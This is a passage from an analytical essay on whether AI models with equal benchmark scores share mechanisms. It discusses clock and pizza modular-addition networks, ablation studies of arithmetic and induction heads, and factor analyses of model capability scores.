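For 10 + 3, the clock method gives the right answer a score of 1 and its nearest rivals 0.87. The pizza formula has an extra factor of |cos 105°|, or 0.26, which reduces these scores to 0.26 and 0.22. The right answer still scores highest, but by a much smaller margin. For 10 + 4, the clock method still gives 2. But the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, every pizza score is zero, and a single pizza circle gives no basis for choosing an answer.

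This weakness didn't affect the trained networks' answers, and both types of network reached perfect accuracy. Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle. The networks also use several circles with different spacings, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another. Carrying and pattern matching give different answers on eight-digit sums, but here there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible problems, so there were no larger sums on which the two methods could give different answers.

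The difference did appear when Zhong and colleagues kept only three circles in each network. The clock network still got every answer right, but the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. With one circle, the pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% overall and zero for pairs a certain distance apart, as the formula predicts for those pairs. The networks' equal scores supported the same predictions about further sums, but not about the effect of removing circles.

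The two networks differed in their attention as well as their seed. *Attention* is the part of a transformer that controls how information from different inputs is combined. The pizza network used a fixed version of it, whereas the clock network could learn its own. As Zhong and colleagues gradually increased learned attention, the networks switched from mostly using the pizza method to mostly using the clock method, and wider networks switched at a higher level of learned attention. A developer could therefore change a network's method without seeing any change in its score.

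In a later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one procedure. They relate it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder alone leaves several candidates, but only 10 fits both. According to McCracken and colleagues, each circle in a network similarly favours a group of candidate answers, and the network combines the groups until one answer stands out. They compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently.

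In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the signals entering the first layer of neurons after attention in clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the signals for each circle formed the same disc-shaped pattern, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation. We would expect this pattern from the pizza method. They conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. One design did produce a different shape, a torus (the surface of a doughnut), when it received the two numbers side by side instead of added together.

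If they are right, the example is a less clean case of multiple realization than it first seemed. But even if the networks share a pattern in one layer, one lost accuracy when it had only three circles and the other didn't. A developer who plans to shrink the networks therefore can't treat them as the same mechanism, even if both carry out the same abstract procedure, although a user who only needs sums can.

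### Runs that go wrong together

Separate runs can also share a failure. Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, trained diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, on sequences of numbers that follow a simple rule:

x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = r × min(xₜ, 1 − xₜ)

Each sequence starts at 0.25 and has its own fixed value of *r*. With *r* = 1.2, it begins 0.25, 0.30, 0.36, 0.432. The 200,000 training sequences had values of *r* spread evenly between 0 and 2, but the model received only the sequences, not the values of *r*. Nishi and colleagues then estimated *r* for each generated sequence. A generated sequence could look plausible on its own, but too many had an *r* between about 1.1 and 1.4, and too few had one above 1.5. Restoring the even spread would require moving about 18.5% of the probability, compared with less than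 2% for real sequences. This figure varied by only about 0.3 percentage points between seeds.

Their explanation is that small errors don't cancel out. Suppose there are only two values of *r*, each with half the sequences. If errors make 10% of the first group look like the second, but only 4% of the second look like the first, the second group's share rises to

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.04) = 0.53

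Nishi and colleagues predicted the shift by imitating a diffusion model's errors, replacing short stretches of real sequences with similar stretches and adding noise. The predictions closely matched trained models on this task and four others, including simulations of a double pendulum and routes through a maze. However, the researchers used the trained models to set the size of the imitated errors, so the predictions were not complete forecasts.

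"Mechanism" in their title means the way errors skew the distribution, not the steps inside the network. The runs may or may not compute in the same way. They agree because they share the typical errors of diffusion models and the structure of the task, which is similar to Block's point that constraints can make unlike realizers behave alike. Only part of the prediction held for other designs. A transformer that generates one step at a time and another type of generative model also skewed the distribution, but by 36.8% and 95% rather than 18.5%.

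Agreement between a few runs is weak evidence that all runs agree. Nishi and colleagues repeated their main experiments with three seeds. Suppose that one run in five is of a rare type that behaves differently. The chance that three runs are all of the same type is

0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52

With ten runs, the chance of missing such a minority is still about 11%. McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs would almost certainly reveal it. They describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on artificial data that fitted two different rules. Copies of some types consistently learned the same rule, while copies of others differed, so the choice of architecture can determine which rule a network learns when the data fit both.

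### From small networks to large ones

Researchers claim to understand the methods of only tiny networks, and their understanding is less complete for networks that are even a little deeper. Among the transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained, only 34% of those with one layer had the circular representations that the clock and pizza methods need, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest also solved the task, by methods that Zhong and colleagues left for later study. McCracken and colleagues believe that their more abstract description fits networks of up to four layers, but modular addition has a structure that legal reasoning, for example, probably lacks. These experiments show that networks with equal scores can respond differently to an intervention, but they can't show how often this happens in large language models.

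The evidence on model size is mixed. The larger image model was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every distorted test, and its runs disagreed less often. Its scores varied less between runs on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast. In Jordan's experiment, the larger BERT had much more real variation between runs than the smaller one. Jordan links this to instability in fine-tuning, which a different training method might reduce.

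All of the language models in these experiments are also small and old by current standards. McCoy and colleagues suggested that broader training data would leave fewer equally good solutions. Current models learn from far more varied text than BERT did, so we shouldn't expect their scores on swapped subjects and objects to range from 0% to 66%, as BERT's did. Cost also means that developers rarely train their largest models from scratch more than once, so outsiders can't easily measure how much another run would have differed. Repeating only the fine-tuning is cheaper, and that was enough to produce the full range of BERT's scores.

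An evaluator with a finished model can test it directly on swapped sentences, which is simpler than estimating the spread between runs. A sample of 50 would give a standard error of at most about seven points, small enough to distinguish a BERT that scores 0% from one that scores 66%. If the developer plans to repeat the fine-tuning next month, she can't test the new model yet, and the spread across past runs is a better guide to its score on those sentences than the current model's result alone.

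## Interpretability studies: do interventions carry over between models?

New questions can show that two models use different mechanisms only if those mechanisms give different answers to some question. An intervention is a stricter test of a capability label because it changes the mechanism directly, so it can distinguish models that agree on every question. Removing circles distinguished the clock and pizza networks in this way. Developers routinely train models further or compress them to save money, so an evaluator would like to know whether two models with equal scores will respond alike to such changes.

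Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of how AI models work internally, rely heavily on *ablation*. They remove some components, usually by setting their output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and measure how much the model's performance falls. For comparison, they remove the same number of components at random. If removing the chosen components lowers accuracy on sums from 95% to 40%, and removing random ones lowers it only to 94%, the chosen components probably contribute to addition. In a related method, *activation patching*, researchers replace a component's output with the output it had for a different input. Suppose a model is computing 20 + 3, and researchers swap in the output a component had when the first number was 50. If the answer shifts towards 53, that output seems to encode the first number.

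Removing components one at a time can underestimate their importance, because some can compensate for others. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a small language model to recall a code word from earlier in a text, and it succeeded 84.3% of the time. Removing each of four components separately lowered its accuracy by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 percentage points, which add up to 36.6. Removing all four together lowered it by 69.2 points.

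### Three accounts of addition

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four open language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They used short problems such as 226 − 68, in which each number is a single *token* (a chunk of text that a model processes). In the smaller Llama model, a subset of components accounted for 96% of performance on these problems. In this subset's middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce the right answers.

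Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 by slightly raising the scores of the answers in that range. No single rule determines the answer, but several together can. In a simplified version, a second rule might favour answers ending in 8, leaving 158, 168 and 178, and a third might favour answers in the 150s, leaving only 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule.

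They tested the account by removing all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell by 29% on average, from an initial 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and fell less on other problems. However, the number of rules that apply to a problem doesn't predict whether a model will get it wrong. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support.

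For each of the four basic arithmetic operations, about 45% of the important neurons mattered only for that operation. Even within one model, then, arithmetic relies on several partly separate mechanisms, so an intervention that damages addition might do much less harm to multiplication.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave a different account of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, on which the models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a straight line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this shape a helix and propose that the models add by a version of the clock method.

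For 36 + 59, the circle that repeats every 10 numbers works as follows:

1. Neighbouring numbers are 36° apart, so 36 is in the same place as 6, at 216°, and 59 is in the same place as 9, at 324°.
2. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°.
3. The number at 180° is 5, so the answer ends in 5.

The position on the circle that repeats every 100 numbers matches both 95 and 195, and the position on the line can distinguish the two. In GPT-J, *attention heads*, the units that move information between tokens, copy both numbers to the end of the problem, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the total, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

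To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number and pasted in their fitted helix for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the number's complete internal state and 3.09 for a polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix. Removing the helix did about as much damage as removing the number's whole state. But they couldn't isolate how layers 14 to 18 combine two helices into one, so their evidence that the model rotates anything is less direct than the evidence that it uses the helix.

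The third account, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), traces the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. A news summary, *Language model mysteries revealed*, reports that the model does mental arithmetic along parallel paths. A blogger's review of the paper compares some of the model's features to entries in a lookup table. One such feature responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. It doesn't distinguish 95 from 85, so another part of the model must supply the rest of the answer.

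### Whether the accounts conflict

GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in both of the first two studies, so differences between models can't fully explain why the two accounts differ. The accounts may describe the same components at different levels of detail. A neuron that favours totals ending in 5 follows a heuristic, and it could do so by reading one position on the circle that repeats every 10 numbers. A neuron that favours totals in a certain range could read the straight line. Claude's lookup entry for 6 and 9 would also fit on such a circle, but a different model may not store numbers the same way.

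The ablation results are also compatible. Damaging one rule mainly affects the problems it applies to, while damaging the helix affects addition in general, as we would expect if many rules read the same helix. The remaining disagreement is about whether the model first computes the total and then reads it off, or whether separate rules together produce an answer without that step. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that a model may combine the clock method with others. The helix for the total affected answers less in Llama 3.1 8B, the best of their three models at addition, than in the other two.

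None of these findings support a forecast for eight-digit sums. In both studies of open models, each number was a single token, and GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones. A model that splits numbers into digits, such as Google's Gemma 2 9B, needs extra steps to combine them. Long sums in real models may require mechanisms that short sums don't, so knowing how a model does short sums may not be enough to predict its performance on long ones, as it was in the invented example of models A and B.

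### When and where a component appears

A finding about one model's components can carry over to another model only if researchers can identify which components correspond. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests five ways components might correspond: they could perform the same function, be in similar positions, develop at the same point in training, have the same relations to other components, or occupy similar regions in the space of possible weights.

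Trott tested timing and position using attention heads that focus on the previous token, which most language models probably find useful. The models came from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers also released copies saved during training. Trott studied nine random seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which makes 36 models in all. Each had the same training data as the others, and Trott examined each at 16 points in training, using sentences from ten English stories. The score for a head *h* on a sentence of *n* tokens is

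R_h = [A_h(2, 1) + A_h(3, 2) + … + A_h(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

Here A_h(3, 2) is the share of the head's attention that goes to the second token when the model processes the third. If the shares in a four-token sentence are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the score is 0.8.

In all four sizes, the highest score of any head rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, when the model had processed about 2 billion of its 300 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variation. In larger models, scores started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher. The average correlation between two models' curves was 0.99 for models of the same size trained with different seeds and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Curves that all start low and rise once will correlate highly anyway, so the shared timing is probably better evidence of similarity than these correlations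 are.

The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest models, the strongest heads usually appeared in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Across sizes, they only loosely tended to be in the middle layers. The numbering of heads within a layer is also arbitrary. A developer therefore can't expect that removing the second head in layer 3 will have the same effect in two different models. She has to find the corresponding head in each model by its behaviour.

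Even that may not be enough to predict the effect of removing a head. Trott measured where the heads attend but did not test what they contribute to the models' predictions. Two heads could appear at the same time and both attend to the previous token, even though one is essential and several other heads can substitute for the second.

### Removing corresponding heads

Xu ran ablations of this kind on Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each have about a billion active parameters. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters in total but uses only some of them for each token. The task was *induction*, or continuing a repeated sequence. If "Finch" followed "Marlowe" earlier in the text, the model should predict "Finch" when "Marlowe" appears again. Xu tested this on 2,000 sequences of random tokens. In each model, Xu removed the attention heads that gave the token after the earlier occurrence at least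 50 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removal | After removing random heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

A few heads with the same attention pattern mattered in all three models, despite their different designs and training data. A finding this general could carry over to a fourth model, but the number of heads is harder to predict. In OLMo, removing the two most specialized heads had the full effect, while in OLMoE, it took four. In Pythia, removing six heads eliminated about 99% of the accuracy, and removing eleven eliminated all of it.

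Pythia and OLMoE had similar accuracy at the start, and only OLMoE got much worse when Xu removed random heads. Each random result in the table comes from a single draw, so this is weak evidence that models with equal scores respond differently. Xu repeated the random removals for a larger set of heads, and over nine draws Pythia's accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 36.05%, so removing heads at random sometimes made it much better at the task. The starting scores are also all very low. OLMo's 1% is 20 correct answers out of 2,000.

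Xu also trained the small code-word model with six different seeds. All six models learned the task, but Xu's method picked out a different set of heads in each. Xu gives detailed results for two of them. In the first, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%, while removing four heads in the last two layers left it at 83.8%. In the second, removing the same late heads cut accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%. Removing the first-layer heads cut it to 25.1%, which conflicts with Xu's claim in a chart caption that one seed's heads have no effect in another seed's model.

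The same intervention on the late heads lowered one model's score by less than a point and the other's by about 25 points, although the models differed only in their seeds and in how long they had trained. Their starting scores were more than 30 points apart, so this comparison doesn't test whether interventions carry over between models with equal scores.

### Compression and further training

A direct test would take models with equal scores, compress or retrain them all in the same way, and compare how much their scores drop. None of the experiments on addition, previous-token heads or induction does this. Removing circles from the clock and pizza networks comes closest, but those networks are tiny and do only modular addition.

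Xu provides some evidence on how well a mechanism survives further training within a single model. The study examined a model with 124 million parameters whose training switched from one collection of English web text to another. The same five heads met the threshold for induction at the end of the first phase and after about half a billion tokens of the second. An evaluator who knows a model's mechanism might therefore expect it to survive a short period of similar training. The result is less helpful for predicting the effect of a larger change, such as training on legal documents or computer code. It also shows only that the heads kept their attention pattern, because Xu did not repeat the ablation after the switch.

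Nikankin and colleagues studied a longer period of Pythia-6.9B's training, from step 23,000, when it could already do arithmetic fairly well, to step 143,000. At the earlier stages they examined, an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution came from neurons that still followed the same rules at the end, and the rest came from neurons that later lost that role. Heuristics were the main source of the model's accuracy throughout, so the general type of mechanism was more stable than the set of neurons that carried it out.

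To predict how compression will affect two models, an evaluator could compress copies of both and retest them. But one pair would not show whether a difference in mechanism explains a difference in results, because two training runs of the same model with different seeds might differ just as much. She would need several runs for each mechanism, enough to see whether the drops in score differ more between mechanisms than among models that share one.

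### When the mapping does the work

Researchers identify a mechanism by matching parts of a network to the steps of an algorithm that people can understand. They propose an algorithm with an intermediate value, such as the carry digit in a sum, and look for a *mapping* that locates this value in the network's internal state. To test the mapping, they run the network on one input, replace the part of its state that supposedly holds the value with the same part from a run on another input, and check whether the answer changes as it would under the algorithm.

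*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that this test can be too easy to pass. If the mapping can be any reversible function, however complicated, any algorithm for a task will match any network that solves it. The proof needs a few further assumptions, such as each layer keeping all the information about the input, which Sutter and colleagues consider reasonable. Roughly, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input and then set the network to whatever state produces the required answer, so the mapping does the calculation that the researcher attributes to the network.

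They demonstrated the problem with Pythia models and a simple language task. Given a passage in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm first checks the order of the names and then chooses one. With a flexible mapping, this algorithm matched the behaviour of untrained models almost perfectly, even though their weights were random and they couldn't do the task. Linear mappings, which can only rotate or reflect the internal state, came close to a perfect match only for fully trained models.

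Allowing only linear mappings would avoid such false matches but could also miss real mechanisms, because networks may store some information non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping should be. Testing on new cases helps detect false matches. For example, their flexible mapping failed on names that were not in the data used to fit it.

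The same danger applies to models A and B. A flexible mapping fitted to four-digit sums might seem to find a carry digit in B, even though B only matches patterns. An evaluator who trusted that result would wrongly predict that B can add eight-digit numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark's method partly guards against this error in their helix account of addition. They used only nine terms for each number, checked that the fit worked for numbers they had left out, and found that a helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no effect on the answers. The helix is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the fitting procedure, but these checks don't settle whether rotation or a set of heuristics better describes how the model uses it.

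### Comparing mechanisms without naming them

An evaluator may only need to know whether two models share a mechanism, not what the mechanism is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test for this. The test creates variants of each model by changing only components that don't affect its answers on the task. It then compares the model's internal states with those of its own variants and those of the other model. If the two models share a mechanism, the model's states should not be consistently more similar to those of its own variants.

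Each of *n* trials makes one such comparison for each model. If *s* is the number of comparisons in which the variant is at least as close, then

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Suppose that in 100 trials the variant is closer 60 times for the first model and 70 times for the second. Then *s* is 130 and congruity is 0.7. If each model is always closer to its own variant, *s* is 200 and congruity is 0. However, congruity can be 1 even when the comparisons are completely lopsided, as with counts of 100 for one model and 0 for the other.

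Sun and Toneva first tried the test on models whose mechanisms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They produced 100 networks for each algorithm. All 600 networks scored at least 96% on the task, but the test detected internal differences between them. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting.

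They then compared models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families on a naming task like the one with Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different mechanisms for it. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier findings, but the families also differ in design and training data, so the scores might partly reflect those differences. That explanation is less plausible for the list task, where networks with the same algorithm had different designs.

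The test still requires some knowledge of each model, because someone has to identify which components don't matter before making the variants. An evaluator may find it most useful for deciding which results to reuse. If two models have equal scores and high congruity on short sums, she could compress one and use the resulting loss as a first estimate for the other. Sun and Toneva compared internal states rather than responses to compression, so she should check that estimate on a few pairs of models before relying on it.

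## Comparisons of many models: predicting untested tasks from scores

An evaluator who can't look inside a model can still compare its scores with those of other models. If models that do well at arithmetic usually do well on legal questions too, a good arithmetic score is some evidence that a model will do well on legal questions, whatever mechanisms the models use. Researchers now have scores for thousands of models on dozens of tests, and several groups have tried to explain those scores with a few underlying abilities.

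### From many scores to a few factors

Their usual method is *factor analysis*, which psychologists have long applied to human intelligence tests. It assumes that each score depends on one or more hidden quantities, called *factors*, plus an error specific to the test. With one factor, and with scores rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the score of model *j* on test *i* is

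xᵢⱼ = λᵢfⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here fⱼ is the model's level on the factor, eᵢⱼ is the error, and λᵢ, the test's *loading*, measures how strongly the score depends on the factor. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so researchers can estimate the loadings from the observed correlations. For example, if the correlations between three tests are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduce all three. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, which here is 81%, 64% and 49%.

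Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models from 2020 to early 2023 on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of test results. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors together explained 82% of the variance, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. This interpretation is partly guesswork, because TruthfulQA, which they had classified as a knowledge test, loaded almost entirely on the reasoning factor, while two deductive reasoning tests loaded only weakly on it. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, and 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere.

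Models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). A single overall score wouldn't show such a trade-off. But the correlations compare different models, so they don't establish how instruction tuning would change any particular model.

A larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), found a strong general factor across 12 tests. The published version uses data from March 2024. It started with 3,862 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and analysed 591 after removing near-duplicates. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, reports that the general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variance.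 Ilić and Gignac left open whether it reflects intelligence or something more like acquired expertise. They had also expected four narrower abilities, as in a standard theory of human intelligence, but found only one narrower ability, which combined knowledge with reading and writing. Their result conflicts less with the three factors found in 2023 than it may seem to, because correlated factors can themselves share a general factor.

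### What else makes scores rise together

Arithmetic and history scores could rise together across models because both rise with model size, even if no model used the same mechanism for both. Suppose each score has a correlation of 0.7 with size, and nothing else connects the two scores. They will then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other, and factor analysis will produce a "general ability" factor that is just size. A model's arithmetic score will help predict its history score in a group of models of mixed sizes, but not among models of equal size.

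Size seems to explain part of the pattern. In the 2023 study, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Kearns examined 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems on which no language model had beaten the average human when researchers chose them. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, so something besides size also connects the scores.

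Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor in earlier studies is an illusion, a stand-in for model size. When Kearns applied ordinary factor analysis to the 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In Kearns's own model, which includes size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But this model also converts the scores to a different scale, to allow for scores that start at the level of guessing and flatten out near 100%. With the conversion but without size, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of scale therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, so the comparison doesn't show that the factor was only size.

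Shared lineage can also produce correlations. Suppose 50 versions of one base model score about 80% on both of two tests, and 50 versions of another score about 40% on both. The correlation across the 100 models will be close to 1, but the evidence comes from only two families, and a third might score 80% on one test and 40% on the other. Ilić and Gignac reduced their sample to 591 models by comparing names and sizes, so descendants of one base model could remain under different names. They obtained similar results with larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, but the same families could dominate all three samples.

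None of this makes the correlations useless for prediction. At the average correlation that Kearns reports for the 591 models, 0.73, a forecast based on one test score has a typical error of

√(1 − 0.73²) = 0.68

standard deviations, compared with 1 for an evaluator who always predicts the average. Knowing one score thus reduces the error by about a third. The forecast is just as good if the correlation comes from size or shared ancestry, provided that the next model comes from the same population. A model trained almost entirely on mathematics might not. The population can also change with time. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis by Krakauer (2026) of four benchmarks, in which the largest component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64% once models that reason at length before answering had arrived.

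### Holding out tasks and families

Researchers can check directly whether scores predict other scores by hiding some of them. Kearns did this for each of the 19 tasks in turn:

1. Estimate every model's abilities from the other 18 tasks.
2. Use the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task to learn how that task depends on those abilities.
3. Predict the highest 20% of scores.

Kearns compared three ways of predicting the hidden scores. The first used only model size. The second, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, summarizes the 18 scores by their principal components. This is similar to factor analysis but does not account for errors specific to one test. The third was Kearns's own model. The table gives the average squared error for the hidden scores. The errors are on the converted scale, so they are easiest to compare within a row.

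| Hidden task | Size alone | Principal components | Kearns's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins in a table | 1.112 | 0.094 | 0.082 |
| Object counting | 0.783 | 0.470 | 0.661 |
| Web of lies | 7.084 | 5.500 | 4.835 |
| Temporal sequences | 25.289 | 10.087 | 5.879 |
| Average of all 19 | 3.561 | 1.473 | 1.156 |

Both methods that used other scores predicted better than size alone on all 19 tasks, so the scores contain useful information that size doesn't. The evidence that Kearns's model is better than principal components is much weaker. Kearns's model had the lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one task, Temporal sequences.

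The test is demanding in one respect, because it requires predicting the strongest performances from weaker ones. But the hidden tasks weren't really untested, since the second step used about 3,500 scores on each of them. An evaluator could do the same for a new task by first trying it on many weaker models, but she couldn't use the method for a task that no model has tried. All 19 tasks also came from one benchmark and had multiple-choice answers, so success at predicting one from the others is weak evidence that the method could predict the quality of a legal memo.

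Kearns also didn't hold out whole families of models. The data used for fitting could include scores from weaker versions of a base model when the task was to predict a stronger version's scores. If so, the forecast might rely on similarities within that family that wouldn't extend to a new one. A more informative test would hide both the task and every model descended from a given base model, and would compare the forecasts with a baseline that uses each model's size and release date. If forecasts succeeded only when a model's relatives were in the data, the evaluator should trust them for the next version of a familiar model but not for a new developer's first model. If they did no better than the baseline, she could skip the factor analysis. Forecasts that passed both checks would give her a reason to rely on scores for new families, though similar training data at different companies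 could still explain the success.

Models may also differ in how well their training happened to prepare them for a test's format. An evaluator could reduce these differences by briefly training every model on the same practice questions before testing. If the models' rankings on different tests then agreed more closely, uneven preparation had probably been hiding something the tests have in common.

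### Profiles of what tasks demand

The factor studies start from scores and look for abilities that might explain them. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) starts from the test questions. It compares a capability to an athlete's high jump. If we know that an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict how she will do at three, but we can't predict this from the fact that she cleared 85% of her jumps unless we also know how high the bars were.

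The researchers measured how demanding each question was with a method called ADeLe, in which a language model rates how much of each capability a question requires. Two models from different companies rated about 19,500 questions from 0 to 5 on capabilities such as memory, planning and social understanding. The researchers started with 18 capabilities, dropped two on which the raters disagreed, and merged those that the same questions tended to require, which left eight. They then used each AI system's right and wrong answers to estimate its level on each of these eight.

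For each capability that a question requires, the *margin* *m* is the system's level minus the question's demand. With two capabilities, and with a constant in the model set to zero, the chance of a right answer is

z = −ln[(e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂)) / 2]

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the margin is 2 for memory and −1 for planning, *z* is −0.36 and the chance of success is 41%. A simple average of the two margins would give 62%. A shortfall in one capability therefore lowers the chance of success more than an equal surplus in another raises it.

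Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated systems whose capabilities they had chosen. The estimated pattern of strengths and weaknesses correlated at 0.92 with the true one. But the simulation used the same formula as the analysis. As the researchers acknowledge, the result shows that the method can recover capabilities if its assumptions hold, but not that real systems combine capabilities according to that formula.

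They then asked 410 employees in six fields of work which capabilities mattered most for their main activities, and combined the answers with the profiles of six systems from Google and OpenAI to produce suitability scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash consistently ranked second, so a single overall ranking would have identified the best system just as well as the detailed profiles did. The profiles might matter more when systems differ more in their capabilities. The scores only compare systems and don't give the probability that a system will do a job correctly. The researchers have not yet checked them against results at work.

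Prunty and colleagues recognize a further difficulty, which comes from multiple realization. They describe what a task demands of a person, but an AI system may do the task another way. People rely on planning to write computer programs, for example, while AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns. In the arithmetic example, a rater would probably say that eight-digit sums demand more memory than four-digit ones. The extra demand might have little effect on model A, which carries digits. Model B struggles with long sums because they are unfamiliar, and a rating of memory demands would reflect this only by chance.

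### What an inference from a score requires

Factor scores and capability profiles both go beyond the observed results, and researchers disagree about what would justify this. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument. A measurement supports a wider conclusion only together with further assumptions, which they write as

M(F) ∧ A → I

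Here M(F) stands for the measured performance of a set of models F, A for the assumptions, and I for the inference. They recommend stating the inference, listing the conditions it needs, collecting evidence for and against each condition, and then narrowing the inference to what the evidence supports.

The simplest inference from a score is to accuracy on new items of the same kind. This inference is sound if the models did not train on the test items, the items are independent draws from a single source, and there are enough of them. Under these conditions, a model that answers 960 out of 1,000 short sums correctly has an estimated accuracy of 96% on further short sums, with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points.

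Broader conclusions require more assumptions. Researchers who treat high scores on ImageNet as evidence of progress in image classification have to assume that the gains extend to other sets of images, and that these sets together represent what they mean by image classification. Conclusions from low scores also require assumptions. In the Fragile Families Challenge, many models predicted young people's life outcomes poorly. Before concluding that such outcomes are unpredictable, researchers would have to rule out other explanations, such as too little data or missing information about the families.

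In a 2026 paper that Reynolds discusses, Freiesleben argues that listing conditions for an inference doesn't explain what a term such as "reasoning" means. He proposes that researchers embed capability benchmarks in a *nomological network*, a set of predicted relations between a capability and other tasks, processes and outcomes. A network for "arithmetic" might predict that models better at arithmetic make fewer mistakes on invoices, and that disabling their carrying step would reduce accuracy more on long sums than on short ones. Each successful prediction would add evidence that the label refers to something beyond the test.

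However, a network made only of test scores can mislead. Reynolds describes work by Jung and colleagues (2026), who gave language models psychological questionnaires designed for people. The models' sexism and racism scores had a correlation of 0.47, in line with the theory behind the questionnaires. But ranking the models by these scores did not recover their ranking on matched practical tasks, which is what would matter to a user. For both sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

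Reynolds thinks an evaluator can check each prediction separately without settling what "reasoning" means. That seems right for someone who only wants to know how a product will perform next month. A network is more useful for predicting the effects of an intervention because it can include claims about mechanisms, which a list of tested uses usually leaves out.

### When two sound inferences don't connect

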